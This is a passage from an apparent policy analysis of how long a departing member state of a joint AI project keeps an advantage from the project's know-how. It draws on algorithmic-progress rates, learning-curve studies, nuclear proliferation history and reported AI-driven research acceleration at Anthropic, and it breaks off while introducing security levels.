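Someone who lacks an efficient method can compensate by using more compute, which gets cheaper as chips improve. The H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers is about 3.2 times the A100's, and the B200's is about 2.3 times the H100's. A buyer gains less than these ratios, because newer chips also cost more and use more power.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2 with nanochat and attributes a sixfold saving over seven years to cheaper hardware. This gives a rough estimate of 29% more computing per dollar each year. The 32-fold gain over ten years that Gundlach and colleagues associate with Moore's law would be about 41% a year. If computing per dollar grows by a factor of p each year, an outsider can match the advantage of a secret that cuts costs by a factor of K by waiting ln K / ln p years for cheaper hardware. At these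 two rates, the wait is three to four years for a secret that cuts costs threefold and between six and a half and nine years for one that cuts them tenfold.

Most serious competitors would spend more rather than wait that long. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and a developer whose compute grows that fast makes up a threefold disadvantage in about eight months.

Cheaper chips help the departing member as well, so its efficiency advantage doesn't shrink. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model costs $100 million to train with the secret and $300 million without it. After a little over four years at 29% a year, an outsider can train that model for $100 million, but the member can do it for $33 million. The ratio is still 3, but the difference has fallen from $200 million to $67 million. The secret has therefore lost two thirds of its dollar value to a buyer who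 wants only that level of capability. But a developer that always spends all it can to stay at the frontier still gets three times as much from its budget with the secret.

### What it saves to know the failures

Experience with the training pipeline depends less on the chips. People who prepare training data learn which filters remove useful text along with the junk. Before a large run, the team has to choose which ideas to test and which small-scale results to trust. During the run, machines break down and the loss sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. The team then goes back to a saved copy of the model and decides whether to skip some data, make smaller weight updates, or look for a faulty chip. Papers usually focus on the recipe that worked, so knowledge of what failed spreads more slowly.

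That knowledge could be worth a lot, because most of the computing that AI companies buy goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI. A simple calculation gives an upper limit on the saving. Let the final run cost 1 unit and the experiments before it cost e units, and let h be the share of those experiments that the departing member can skip because it already knows the results. It then spends less than an outsider by this factor:

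**saving = (1 + e) / (1 + (1 − h) × e)**

| Cost of experiments relative to the final run (e) | Half of them skipped (h = 0.5) | Four fifths skipped (h = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 4 | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 9 | 1.8-fold | 3.6-fold |

With these illustrative values, a member that can skip half the experiments always saves less than half the total cost, however expensive the experiments are. The saving therefore depends heavily on how many old results still apply to the next model.

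Copying has not spared MiniMax and Zhipu AI most of the cost of experiments, and it is unclear why. Papers may leave out the failures, in which case a departing member who knew about them would save a good deal. Or each developer may have to repeat many tests with its own data, chips and model sizes, in which case the member would have to repeat them too. Some of the spending also goes on new ideas, which knowledge of past failures can't replace.

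A record of failures can mislead. Training with human feedback made small models worse and large ones better, so a team that tested it early, on small models, and rejected it would have brought home a false lesson. To learn from a failure, the member needs to know why the method failed and at what scale. An engineer who only heard in a meeting that it failed may not know either.

### Measured differences between developers

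Mertens and colleagues come closest to measuring what one developer's staff know that another's don't. They fitted the following equation to their 809 models, none of which is a reasoning model:

**ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder**

Here y is the score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. "Period" is the progress shared by all developers across three stretches of time. "Developer" is a fixed bonus for each of ten large developers and for three groups of others, and "remainder" is the part of an individual model's y that the other terms don't explain. Dividing a developer's bonus by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives how many times more its compute counts than a small developer's. Microsoft's bonus of 1.41, for example, gives a factor of about 60.

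Across all the models, training compute explains 32% of the differences in performance, and the developer explains 14%. Mertens and colleagues summarize the developer's share as 14 to 18%, though it reaches 34% in one subset. Almost half of the differences are specific to individual models.

The 14 to 18% share is small because training compute in the sample varies more than 1,300-fold between the 5th and 95th percentiles, so almost anything else would explain little of the variation. It doesn't show that know-how adds only that much to a model. A departing member would care about the factor, which the study estimates poorly for the developers that a joint project would most resemble. By the study's conversion, OpenAI's bonus corresponds to a factor of about 10 and Anthropic's to about 9. But moving OpenAI's estimate by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 1.4 to about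 80, so the data are compatible with either a very large advantage or hardly any.

The estimates for Microsoft and Nvidia are much more precise, but they may be weak evidence of engineers' skill. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to pass a modest score in the study, is a cut-down, distilled version of a larger Nvidia model, and the study doesn't count the larger model's training compute. The comparison group has a similar problem, because most of the 809 models are variants of 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues credit each variant with its base model's training text. Many of the small developers in the sample therefore probably adapted someone else's model and never trained a large one from scratch.

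Compute accounts for 77% of the performance of the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best late model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By an outside estimate, GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. The difference between Meta's and OpenAI's company-specific advantages was equivalent to only a little over a twofold increase in compute. A departing member that used all of OpenAI's methods with Meta's earlier compute budget would not have come near GPT-4.5's performance.

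The 41-fold spread in efficiency between models from the same developers is roughly the difference between scoring 35% and 65% with the same compute. Besides specialization and luck, the spread may reflect experience, since the unexplained variation includes the effects of anything a developer learned along the way. But GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standard, despite what the company's staff had learned by then. People who leave a project may not know which choices made its best models good.

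### Whether a team that stops training would forget

Factories make things more cheaply as they gain experience. Economists usually describe this with a learning curve, in which the cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage, often around 20%, each time total output doubles. Some studies also account for forgetting by treating experience as a stock that grows with every unit built and loses a fixed share each month.

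The two best-known estimates of how fast manufacturers lose production experience are far apart. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner, and Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships in the Second World War. The monthly losses usually quoted from them are about 4% for the aircraft and 25% for the ships. If production stopped for a year, 61% of the experience would remain for the aircraft (0.96^12) and 3% for the ships (0.75^12). If each doubling of experience cuts unit cost by 20%, the next aircraft would cost about 17% more than before the stop, and the next ship would cost about three times as much.

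There is also evidence against forgetting, some of it from the same aircraft. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* reports that costs at the makers of the L-1011 and the MD-80 rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. The economists think this happened because supervisors and managers took the strikers' places on the production line and kept the knowledge of how to build the aircraft.

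The findings may be compatible. During a strike, the firm keeps its managers and most of the workers come back. When orders fall off for years, people leave for good and take their experience with them. If this explanation is right, an organization loses skill mainly because its people leave, and the monthly rate of loss depends on how many stay.

How quickly a departing member lost know-how would depend partly on whether its team kept working. If the team stayed together and went on training models of a moderate size, its engineers would still be preparing data, writing kernels and repairing broken runs, and would lose practice only in the problems that appear in the largest runs. If the member needed a year to build data centres and had nothing for the team to do, private companies would offer its best people several times a government salary. It could then lose know-how at a rate closer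 to the shipyards' than to the aircraft maker's.

A factory that slows down keeps its drawings and records. The member would be worse off in this respect, because the project owns the code and the logs of failed runs, and the member's staff would leave without them. They would have to rebuild from memory, and they would forget the exact settings first. Losing the settings for an old chip or a smaller model would not matter, because those would have needed replacing anyway. No study has measured how quickly AI engineers lose other skills, such as telling a faulty chip from a faulty idea.

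The strikes suggest that it matters which engineers go home. The aircraft makers could carry on because some people understood the whole production line. Ten engineers who each know one part of a training pipeline might be unable to restart it, while two who have managed the entire process could teach others. A strictly compartmentalized project would have few people who know the whole process, and it could decide which countries they came from.

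## When out-of-date knowledge is still enough

Methods that are years behind the project's may be good enough for a departing member that isn't trying to keep up. If an AI system can help someone make a biological weapon, it can do so even if the project has since built a much better one, and the member needs to reach that level only once. With code for last year's chips and engineers who are losing practice, the member would do badly in a race with the project, but it may still reach that level.

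On this view, going out of date makes knowledge less valuable only where people compete. In share trading or a court case, whoever has the slightly better system gets most of the reward, so last year's methods are worth little. But how dangerous a capability is depends on what people can do with it, not on whether someone else has a better system.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of how dangerous capabilities spread. A developer spends an amount of money i on training compute. The state of chip technology, f_h, determines how many operations the money buys, and the state of algorithms, f_a, determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

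**performance = f_a(f_h(i))**

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. Reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance each year (the performance effect).

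Pilz and colleagues then imagine three developers with large, medium and small budgets, and a "Capability X" that appears once a model performs well enough. At first nobody can reach it. As efficiency improves, the largest developer reaches it, then the medium one, and eventually an individual. By that time the largest developer has moved far beyond Capability X, but the others still have it.

The basic model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Pilz and colleagues later drop this assumption, noting that the leading developers publish less and less and that their improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. A member leaving a joint project would spread improvements in the same way, but on a much larger scale. The model is purely conceptual, and its graphs show the direction of change but not its speed, so the timing has to come from the measured rates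 of algorithmic progress.

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that public methods become three times as efficient each year. After four years, it would take 10^26 / 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the largest training runs also grew fivefold a year, the frontier's effective compute would grow about 50,000-fold over those four years. A state that trained such a model in the fourth year would still have the dangerous capability, even though it was far behind the frontier.

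### Bringing the date forward

A state with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute will reach the capability in four years using only public methods. If it leaves the project with secrets that make its training ten times as efficient, and can add public improvements to them, it will get there in 23 months. That is 25 months sooner, the head start a tenfold advantage gives at this catch-up rate. If public methods improve faster, the state will reach the capability sooner with or without the secrets, and the secrets will save it less time.

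| Yearly improvement in public methods | Months to reach the capability without the secrets | Months with them | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 48 | 23 | 25 |
| 6-fold | 29 | 14 | 15 |
| 16-fold | 19 | 9 | 10 |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the state's computing power stays the same. If it doubled every year, the gain in the first row would fall from 25 months to 15, because the state would reach the threshold sooner even without the secrets.

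The table also assumes that the secrets still work alongside newer public methods. If they don't, this member gains nothing from them. Its old methods need 10^25 FLOP, about eight times what it can use, so it has to wait the full four years for public methods to become good enough. A member that could use 10^25 FLOP would cross the threshold with its old methods as soon as it could train a model. Knowledge that has stopped improving is therefore most dangerous when the member that has it also has a lot of computing power.

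Some dangerous capabilities may not need much compute. Pilz and colleagues expect most of them to appear first in very large general-purpose models, but they note that AlphaFold took only 10^20 FLOP to train, about a thousandth as much as GPT-3, and that similar biological tools could play a part in weapons development. Almost any member would have enough chips to train such a tool, so a tenfold saving in compute would hardly matter, and the useful secret would be how to build the tool at all.

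The argument that a departing member's know-how only brings a date forward assumes that outsiders would eventually develop the capability anyway. If they never would, the know-how creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. And even if a private company already has the capability when the member leaves, a government that has quarrelled with its former partners may use it very differently.

### When a few months matter

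Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users the critical period. Governments can use it to prepare, for example by controlling laboratory equipment or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Suppose such a measure takes 12 months to put in place and, without a leak, the capability would reach a hostile state in 15 months. If leaked know-how from the project lets the state get the capability six months sooner, the state will have it for three months before the defence is ready. If the defence took only three months, it would be ready before the state had the capability, even with the leak.

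Defenders may also have better models. The project could use its newest systems to find and fix software flaws before someone with a weaker model can exploit them. In that case, the departing member's lag behind the project does give protection, even though nobody is competing for first place. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. For example, an excellent protein model may not readily find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

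A few months would also matter if developers had agreed to pause. Pilz and colleagues think that a collective pause is likely to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability, so it could end early if even one more actor obtained it. A state that briefly had access could also use it to break into its neighbours' networks or develop a weapon, and would keep what it had gained after everyone else caught up.

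The threshold argument changes how to value each month of head start, though it doesn't make know-how valuable forever. In commercial competition, six months may be worth six months of extra sales. With a dangerous capability, the same six months could be worth almost nothing or more than everything else the project protects, depending on how long the defences take to put in place.

### Old centrifuge designs

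In one case from the nuclear industry, old know-how remained good enough. Urenco, founded in 1971, is a consortium through which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. Enriched uranium can be used in bombs as well as power stations, so the centrifuge designs were secret, but security was loose. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a snack shop inside the centrifuge building at Almelo, in the Netherlands, and says workers without full clearance regularly passed through the building.

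According to a book extract from Simon & Schuster, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan joined a Dutch engineering consultancy in May 1972 that was a subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner. He copied centrifuge blueprints after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), he then returned to Pakistan and used the designs and his European contacts to build the plant that produced the material for the country's first bomb.

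At least some of what he took was up to date at the time. A secret Dutch report of 1979 found that he had obtained parts of a very advanced centrifuge technology, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on nuclear energy. The version parliament received did not mention this finding, and the full report became public only in 2005.

Urenco went on to build more modern machines, but the first two Pakistani models followed its early designs. Khan later sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Iran received its first set in 1987 and ran its first complete group of linked centrifuges in April 2006, about three decades after Khan had copied the originals. Iraq suspected a trap and turned Khan down. With help from disaffected German engineers, it had built and tested a modified version of another old Urenco design by January 1991.

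Khan's knowledge was out of date by Urenco's standards long before 1987, but it was still worth buying. Urenco needed efficient machines to compete with other suppliers of reactor fuel, while a government that wants a weapon can tolerate much less efficient ones.

However, there is evidence that Pakistan and the others might have managed without him. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a report by Union Carbide, a contractor to the American nuclear authorities. The report concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, and would need help from more experienced countries only to build it quickly. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that developing countries may already have the technical ability they need. According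 to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. He also found that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

If Kemp is right, Khan saved Pakistan time but did not give it anything it could never have developed without him. The amount of time is uncertain, but it could easily have been years, which was important because neighboring India had just tested a nuclear device.

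Iran's slow progress is also evidence that an adequate design isn't enough. Iran took almost 19 years to get from its first blueprints to its first complete group of machines, and a diplomatic suspension explains only about two of those years. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, gives a general reason for such delays, which is a lack of tacit knowledge, or skill that people acquire by doing something and can't fully write down. Dennis argues that this lack probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

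His American example is the weapons laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952, which had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Its first two test devices still failed. The designers had never built a bomb, though they had also made the task harder by trying new designs. Khan's customers likewise had drawings but no experienced people, whereas a departing member has the experience without the documents.

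### Britain after 1946

Britain is a closer parallel to a departing member. In 1943 it merged its atomic bomb project with the American one, and Fakley, in *The British Mission*, counts 19 British scientists at Los Alamos. Six of them headed joint groups and a seventh headed a section. But the Americans kept the British out of the groups working on one of the most important subjects, the preparation, chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium.

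In August 1946 the United States passed a law that ended technical cooperation from the following January. British scientists still working in America lost access to papers they had written only days before. A British cabinet committee decided in January 1947 to build a bomb anyway, and put William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, in charge of designing it. Britain tested the bomb on 3 October 1952, less than six years after that decision.

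Britain became the third country with nuclear weapons when it tested its first atomic bomb. One month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which made the British design obsolete. A British minister had warned Churchill as early as 1942 that the country's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". He was right as far as a race with the Americans was concerned, but the outdated bomb could still destroy a city.

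It is hard to say how much of this Britain owed to Los Alamos, because what the British learned in America can't be separated from what they brought with them. Fakley, a senior scientific adviser at the British defence ministry, believed that the postwar programme would have gone very differently without the wartime collaboration. But British scientists had done much of the early work themselves. In 1940 two physicists in Birmingham worked out that a fairly small amount of uranium would be enough for a bomb.

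Soviet spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, supplied documents from Los Alamos, and by Dennis's account the Soviet Union then took four years to build a nuclear industry and a bomb. Britain had employed Fuchs and his colleagues, yet it took longer, partly because it lacked money and materials. It was close to bankruptcy, and its two plutonium-producing reactors did not start until October 1950 and June 1951.

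Excluding British scientists from plutonium production did not change the outcome. Those who had worked in America even argued for a plutonium bomb, although they knew too little about producing or extracting the metal. Britain had to learn how to do both, with some help from earlier work at an Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. No one seems to have measured how long the exclusion delayed Britain, but the delay was at most part of those six years.

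Britain also developed the hydrogen bomb without American help. The government approved the work in July 1954, and a successful test followed in November 1957, five years after the first American one. A few of the wartime staff had heard early ideas about such weapons, but most of the American work came after they had left. When the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons had developed in remarkably similar ways over the previous 11 years, according to Fakley. This supports the view that a capable state usually succeeds eventually, and that secrets mainly affect how long it takes.

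### Slow public progress

In both nuclear cases, a state without inside knowledge could not wait for someone to publish a better method. The American law of 1946 kept weapons information even from allies, and a British government notice stopped newspapers from printing details of atomic weapons. For a long time only nuclear powers and their close allies had centrifuges. Know-how often moved with individuals, such as Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, American intelligence agents persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, and that work led to a new generation of machines in the United States and in the countries that later formed Urenco.

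If public methods became only 10% more efficient each year, a threefold advantage would last more than 11 years, compared with one year at AI's threefold rate. The 10% figure is invented, and efficiency is only a rough measure of progress towards a bomb, but the difference shows why AI know-how shouldn't be expected to last as long as Khan's blueprints, which remained useful for decades. If today's rates of public progress continue, a departing member's know-how will probably bring a dangerous capability forward by months or a couple of years.

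Outsiders can catch up even when a technology does not change. Kemp argues that centrifuges spread because states' own industrial abilities grew while the technology stayed the same. In AI, cheaper chips could likewise let outsiders reach a dangerous capability even if publication slowed.

Another difference is that the threshold for a nuclear weapon is fixed, while the threshold for some AI capabilities could rise. Nobody has found a defence that makes a 1952-type bomb harmless, but a model that could break into most networks today may fail once their owners repair the flaws it can exploit. In the earlier example, the compute needed for a capability fell from 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in four years. If better defences doubled the effective compute an attacker needed each year, the requirement would fall only to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A departing member's old methods would then be much less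 useful for cyberattacks. The human body can't be repaired in this way, so a model that could help design a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

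## How research bans, secrecy and automated research change the rate of ageing

Nuclear secrets stayed useful for decades partly because governments kept outside research slow. The founders of a joint AI project could try to do the same by banning rival developers or keeping the project's models out of public reach. Either policy would lower the catch-up rate, which is a fixed input to the head-start formula. AI systems that do AI research could lengthen or shorten a departing member's head start, depending on who has them.

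### A ban on outside development

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would outlaw all other training runs above a compute threshold, make cloud providers enforce the rule, and lower the threshold as methods improve. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as ones that read medical images. The facility would compartmentalise its research. Its scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty for breaking them, and promise not to work on similar projects after leaving.

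That last promise might hold back an engineer who resigns, but it would do little when a whole country leaves, because that country's government would have to enforce the promise against engineers it wants for that kind of work.

MIRI's draft treaty, which contains *Article XV*, would restrict research as well as training. It would forbid people and firms in member states from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing or equipping banned research anywhere. Inspectors would interview researchers, and auditors would work inside selected organizations. Former AI developers would get funded jobs in safer research, partly to make it more expensive for other states to hire them. A joint project could adopt the same restrictions to protect its monopoly, though MIRI's treaty doesn't set one up.

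Nobody has measured how much such a ban would slow outsiders, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give a rough idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts their result at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, for pre-training alone. If a ban confined outsiders to small training runs, 1.5-fold a year would be a reasonable guess for their rate of progress.

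At that rate, a threefold advantage lasts about 32 months instead of 12, and a tenfold advantage lasts 68 months instead of 25. Compartments that cut a departing member's advantage from tenfold to threefold would shorten that member's head start by 36 months instead of 13. The ban makes the project safer from rivals, but it also keeps each secret useful for almost three times as long.

A ban on publishing would also leave the departing member with much less to read, so the formula's assumption that the member makes no further progress would be more realistic.

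These figures depend on nearly everyone taking part. MIRI warns that a few researchers who moved to a country outside the treaty could give it a disproportionate boost. However, it expects a country with few chips to need many years to offset the members' advantage in computing. If a country outside the treaty improved its methods twofold a year, a threefold advantage over it would last 19 months, even if everyone else had slowed to 1.5-fold.

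A ban also makes the know-how harder to use. Once a member leaves, its large training runs are illegal like anyone else's. Under MIRI's draft, the remaining members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, then seize or disable hardware. The departing member's best option might be to stay below the compute threshold and rely on its better methods. Lowering the threshold in line with public methods, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest, would not prevent this. If a member's methods needed only a tenth of the compute, the project would have to set the threshold ten times lower than public methods justify, either for that country alone or for everyone, to hold it to the same level of capability.

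### A leader that stops releasing models

A project could slow outsiders without a ban by keeping its best models internal. Outsiders would then have no outputs to distil, and they wouldn't get the kind of signal that o1 gave OpenAI's competitors that a method works.

Companies already keep their leading models internal for months before release, mainly for testing, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition, but did not plan to release it for months. The article argues that companies will have a stronger reason to wait once models can speed up AI research, because selling access would give competitors the same help, and some important systems might never be released.

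The newest evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, uses internal data that outsiders don't normally see. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data covered three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up.

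Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up in detail would risk giving others a road map, and that the information was commercially sensitive. Both reasons hold only if competitors don't already have the information. Anthropic may be wrong about that, but it has the strongest incentive to find out, so its decision is some evidence that leading companies still have exclusive know-how. The decision doesn't show how long that know-how stays exclusive.

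Suppose outsiders catch up sixfold a year when they can distil the leader's models and threefold when they can't. Withholding the models would then make a tenfold advantage last 25 months instead of 15. It would also delay the signal that prompts outsiders to copy a method. If they would copy a method four months after seeing it in a product, and the project keeps the product internal for a year, the method stays exclusive for 16 months unless someone discovers it independently.

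After a departure, however, the project no longer controls that signal, because the member can launch a product of its own.

Withholding also achieves little if other leaders keep selling access to models of similar quality, because outsiders can distil those instead. Withholding works best alongside a ban, or when the project is well ahead of everyone else. The founders would still want some benefit from their investment. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC start by sharing scientific results, such as new medicines, rather than the systems that produced them. A new medicine would show outsiders that the system works but give them very little to distil.

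If the public can't use the project's models, the answers that staff get from them become more valuable. A delegation could save those answers and take them home as training data that nobody else could obtain. The roughly 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models would fit on a memory stick. Dividing research among teams wouldn't prevent this, so the project would also have to limit and record what its staff ask the models.

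Secrecy on all sides makes it harder for the project to judge what its own secrets are worth. If private companies hide their best work, the project may be guarding a method that two or three of them already use. According to KSL, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how fast the company's progress was accelerating.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research its own AI does. Raj gives the main figures in *AI is now building AI*. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close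 direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents worked at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Those figures show who does the work, but not how much faster it gets done. Anthropic estimates the speed-up in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. The estimate was 1.5-fold or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz, and 1.7-fold in the card for Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

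METR's estimate is higher, partly because it includes the unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but is very uncertain about that share.

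The true acceleration may be smaller. Infobae reports that METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for problems including its sample size and framing. Even if the staff were right about their own work, the company would not speed up 12-fold. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so faster coding can lengthen the queue for review.

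### What a doubling would do to the head start

METR's result can't go straight into the head-start formula, because it describes growth in capability, which comes from compute as well as methods. A rough conversion is possible, though. Assume that, before the speed-up, Anthropic's methods improved threefold a year and its training compute grew fivefold, the historical rates in the RAND report. Effective compute then grew 15-fold a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace requires 15², or 225-fold growth. If compute still grows fivefold, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 225 / 5 = 45. For a speed-up of a, the general formula is:

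**yearly gain from methods = 15^a / 5**

| Speed-up (a) | Yearly gain from methods | Head start if K = 3 | Head start if K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 3 | 12 months | 25 months |
| 1.3 | 7 | 6.9 months | 14 months |
| 2 | 45 | 3.5 months | 7.3 months |
| 3 | 675 | 2.0 months | 4.2 months |

The larger factors are hard to believe. They include the effects of better data and anything else that raises scores without more training compute, and they are too high if METR's index overstates the gains. The head starts are less sensitive to such errors because they depend on the logarithm of the rate.

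This table applies only to outsiders who progress as fast as Anthropic. For a joint project, the leading private companies are outsiders. A departing member's knowledge could lose its value to them within months. A developer without equally good research AI would take much longer to catch up.

If only the project has such AI, it has the opposite effect on the head start. Suppose the project's secret methods improve 45-fold a year while public methods improve threefold. After one year, anyone who knows all the project's methods has a 15-fold advantage over outsiders, which is a head start of 30 months at the public rate of improvement. Each month a member stays inside adds about two and a half months to its head start. If the project's methods improved only sixfold a year, a month inside would add about 19 days.

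In that case the remaining members would have good reason to stop sharing as soon as they learned that a member planned to go.

Automated research could also reduce how much knowledge the member's staff take home. When an AI agent leads a task, the person supervising it knows the instruction and sees the result, but may never learn the details of how the agent produced it. The project can keep those details in code and logs. Nobody seems to have studied how much researchers remember of work that AI did for them. If they remember very little, a delegation that leaves in 2027 might take home less knowledge than one of the same size that left in 2023, even though the project has accumulated far more.

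### Whether the acceleration will continue

Much depends on whether faster research leads to better AI, which then makes research faster still, without any extra staff or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and gives a condition for it:

**return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of methods on capability > 1**

The return to research is how fast methods have improved relative to the growth in research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, which gives a value of 1. The effect of methods on capability is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive.

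Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a later model. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. This is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the economists expect the gain per point to keep rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

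METR's assessment came out seven weeks later and doesn't settle the question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. In the model, organizations that share their improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even if none of them could do so alone. If so, a joint project that stopped publishing might slow outsiders by more than the loss of its own methods would. A member that left would also lose access to the shared improvements, and its own research might not speed up in the same way.

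If outsiders' progress accelerates, the formula overstates the head start, especially for large advantages. Suppose their methods improve threefold a year at first, and the logarithm of that yearly factor doubles every year. A threefold advantage would last about nine months instead of the 12 the formula gives, and a tenfold advantage would last between 15 and 16 months instead of 25.

Progress may also come only in a short burst. Suppose training depends on two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper would cut the total from 100 to 55, and even making it free would cut it only to 50. A departing member's knowledge of the improved process would soon be out of date, but its knowledge of the other would last.

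METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in that conclusion and changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment. Experiments might be an obstacle, because they used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and AI that produces ideas faster does not by itself provide more chips for testing them.

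### Rediscovering what the project withheld

A departing member could also use AI to work out what compartments had kept from it. Suppose again that compartments cut a member's advantage from tenfold to threefold, and its head start from 25 months to 12. If its AI rediscovers the missing methods after four months and outsiders don't find them, the head start goes back to 25 months. The compartments would then have held the member back for only four months.

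Outsiders with the same AI could look for the same methods, but the member would know better where to look. Its engineers might have heard that another team had halved training costs by changing the data, even if they never learned what the change was.

The member would need a capable model, enough chips to run experiments, and a reliable way to check its results. Current tests of AI research ability don't show that the member could succeed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced about 20% of the results in a benchmark of published research in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later. But the systems had the original code and data, which a departing member would not have.

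AI would probably rediscover some secrets much sooner than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help most where results are quick and easy to check, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. Testing whether a kernel runs faster takes minutes, while testing an architecture whose advantage appears only in large models takes large, expensive experiments. Compartments would therefore protect architectures for longer than kernels, provided that the member has few chips.

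The same tools could weaken a research ban. MIRI's inspectors would rely partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers, and a laboratory where AI agents do most of the work has fewer people who could reveal banned research. The laboratory would still need chips to run the agents, so inspectors would have to depend more on finding and counting chips.

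## What compartmentalization costs, and when it pays

A project that keeps an architecture from a member who might leave also keeps it from colleagues who could have improved it. The restriction helps only if a member withdraws, but the project loses those colleagues' help from the first day until the rules end.

### One question at five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels. The first should stop amateurs, and the fifth should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. To show what the levels mean for daily work, they follow Dr. Chen, a fictional data researcher at an AI company. Another team at the company has a training recipe that needs much less compute than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen has to decide which data to prioritize next, so she wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

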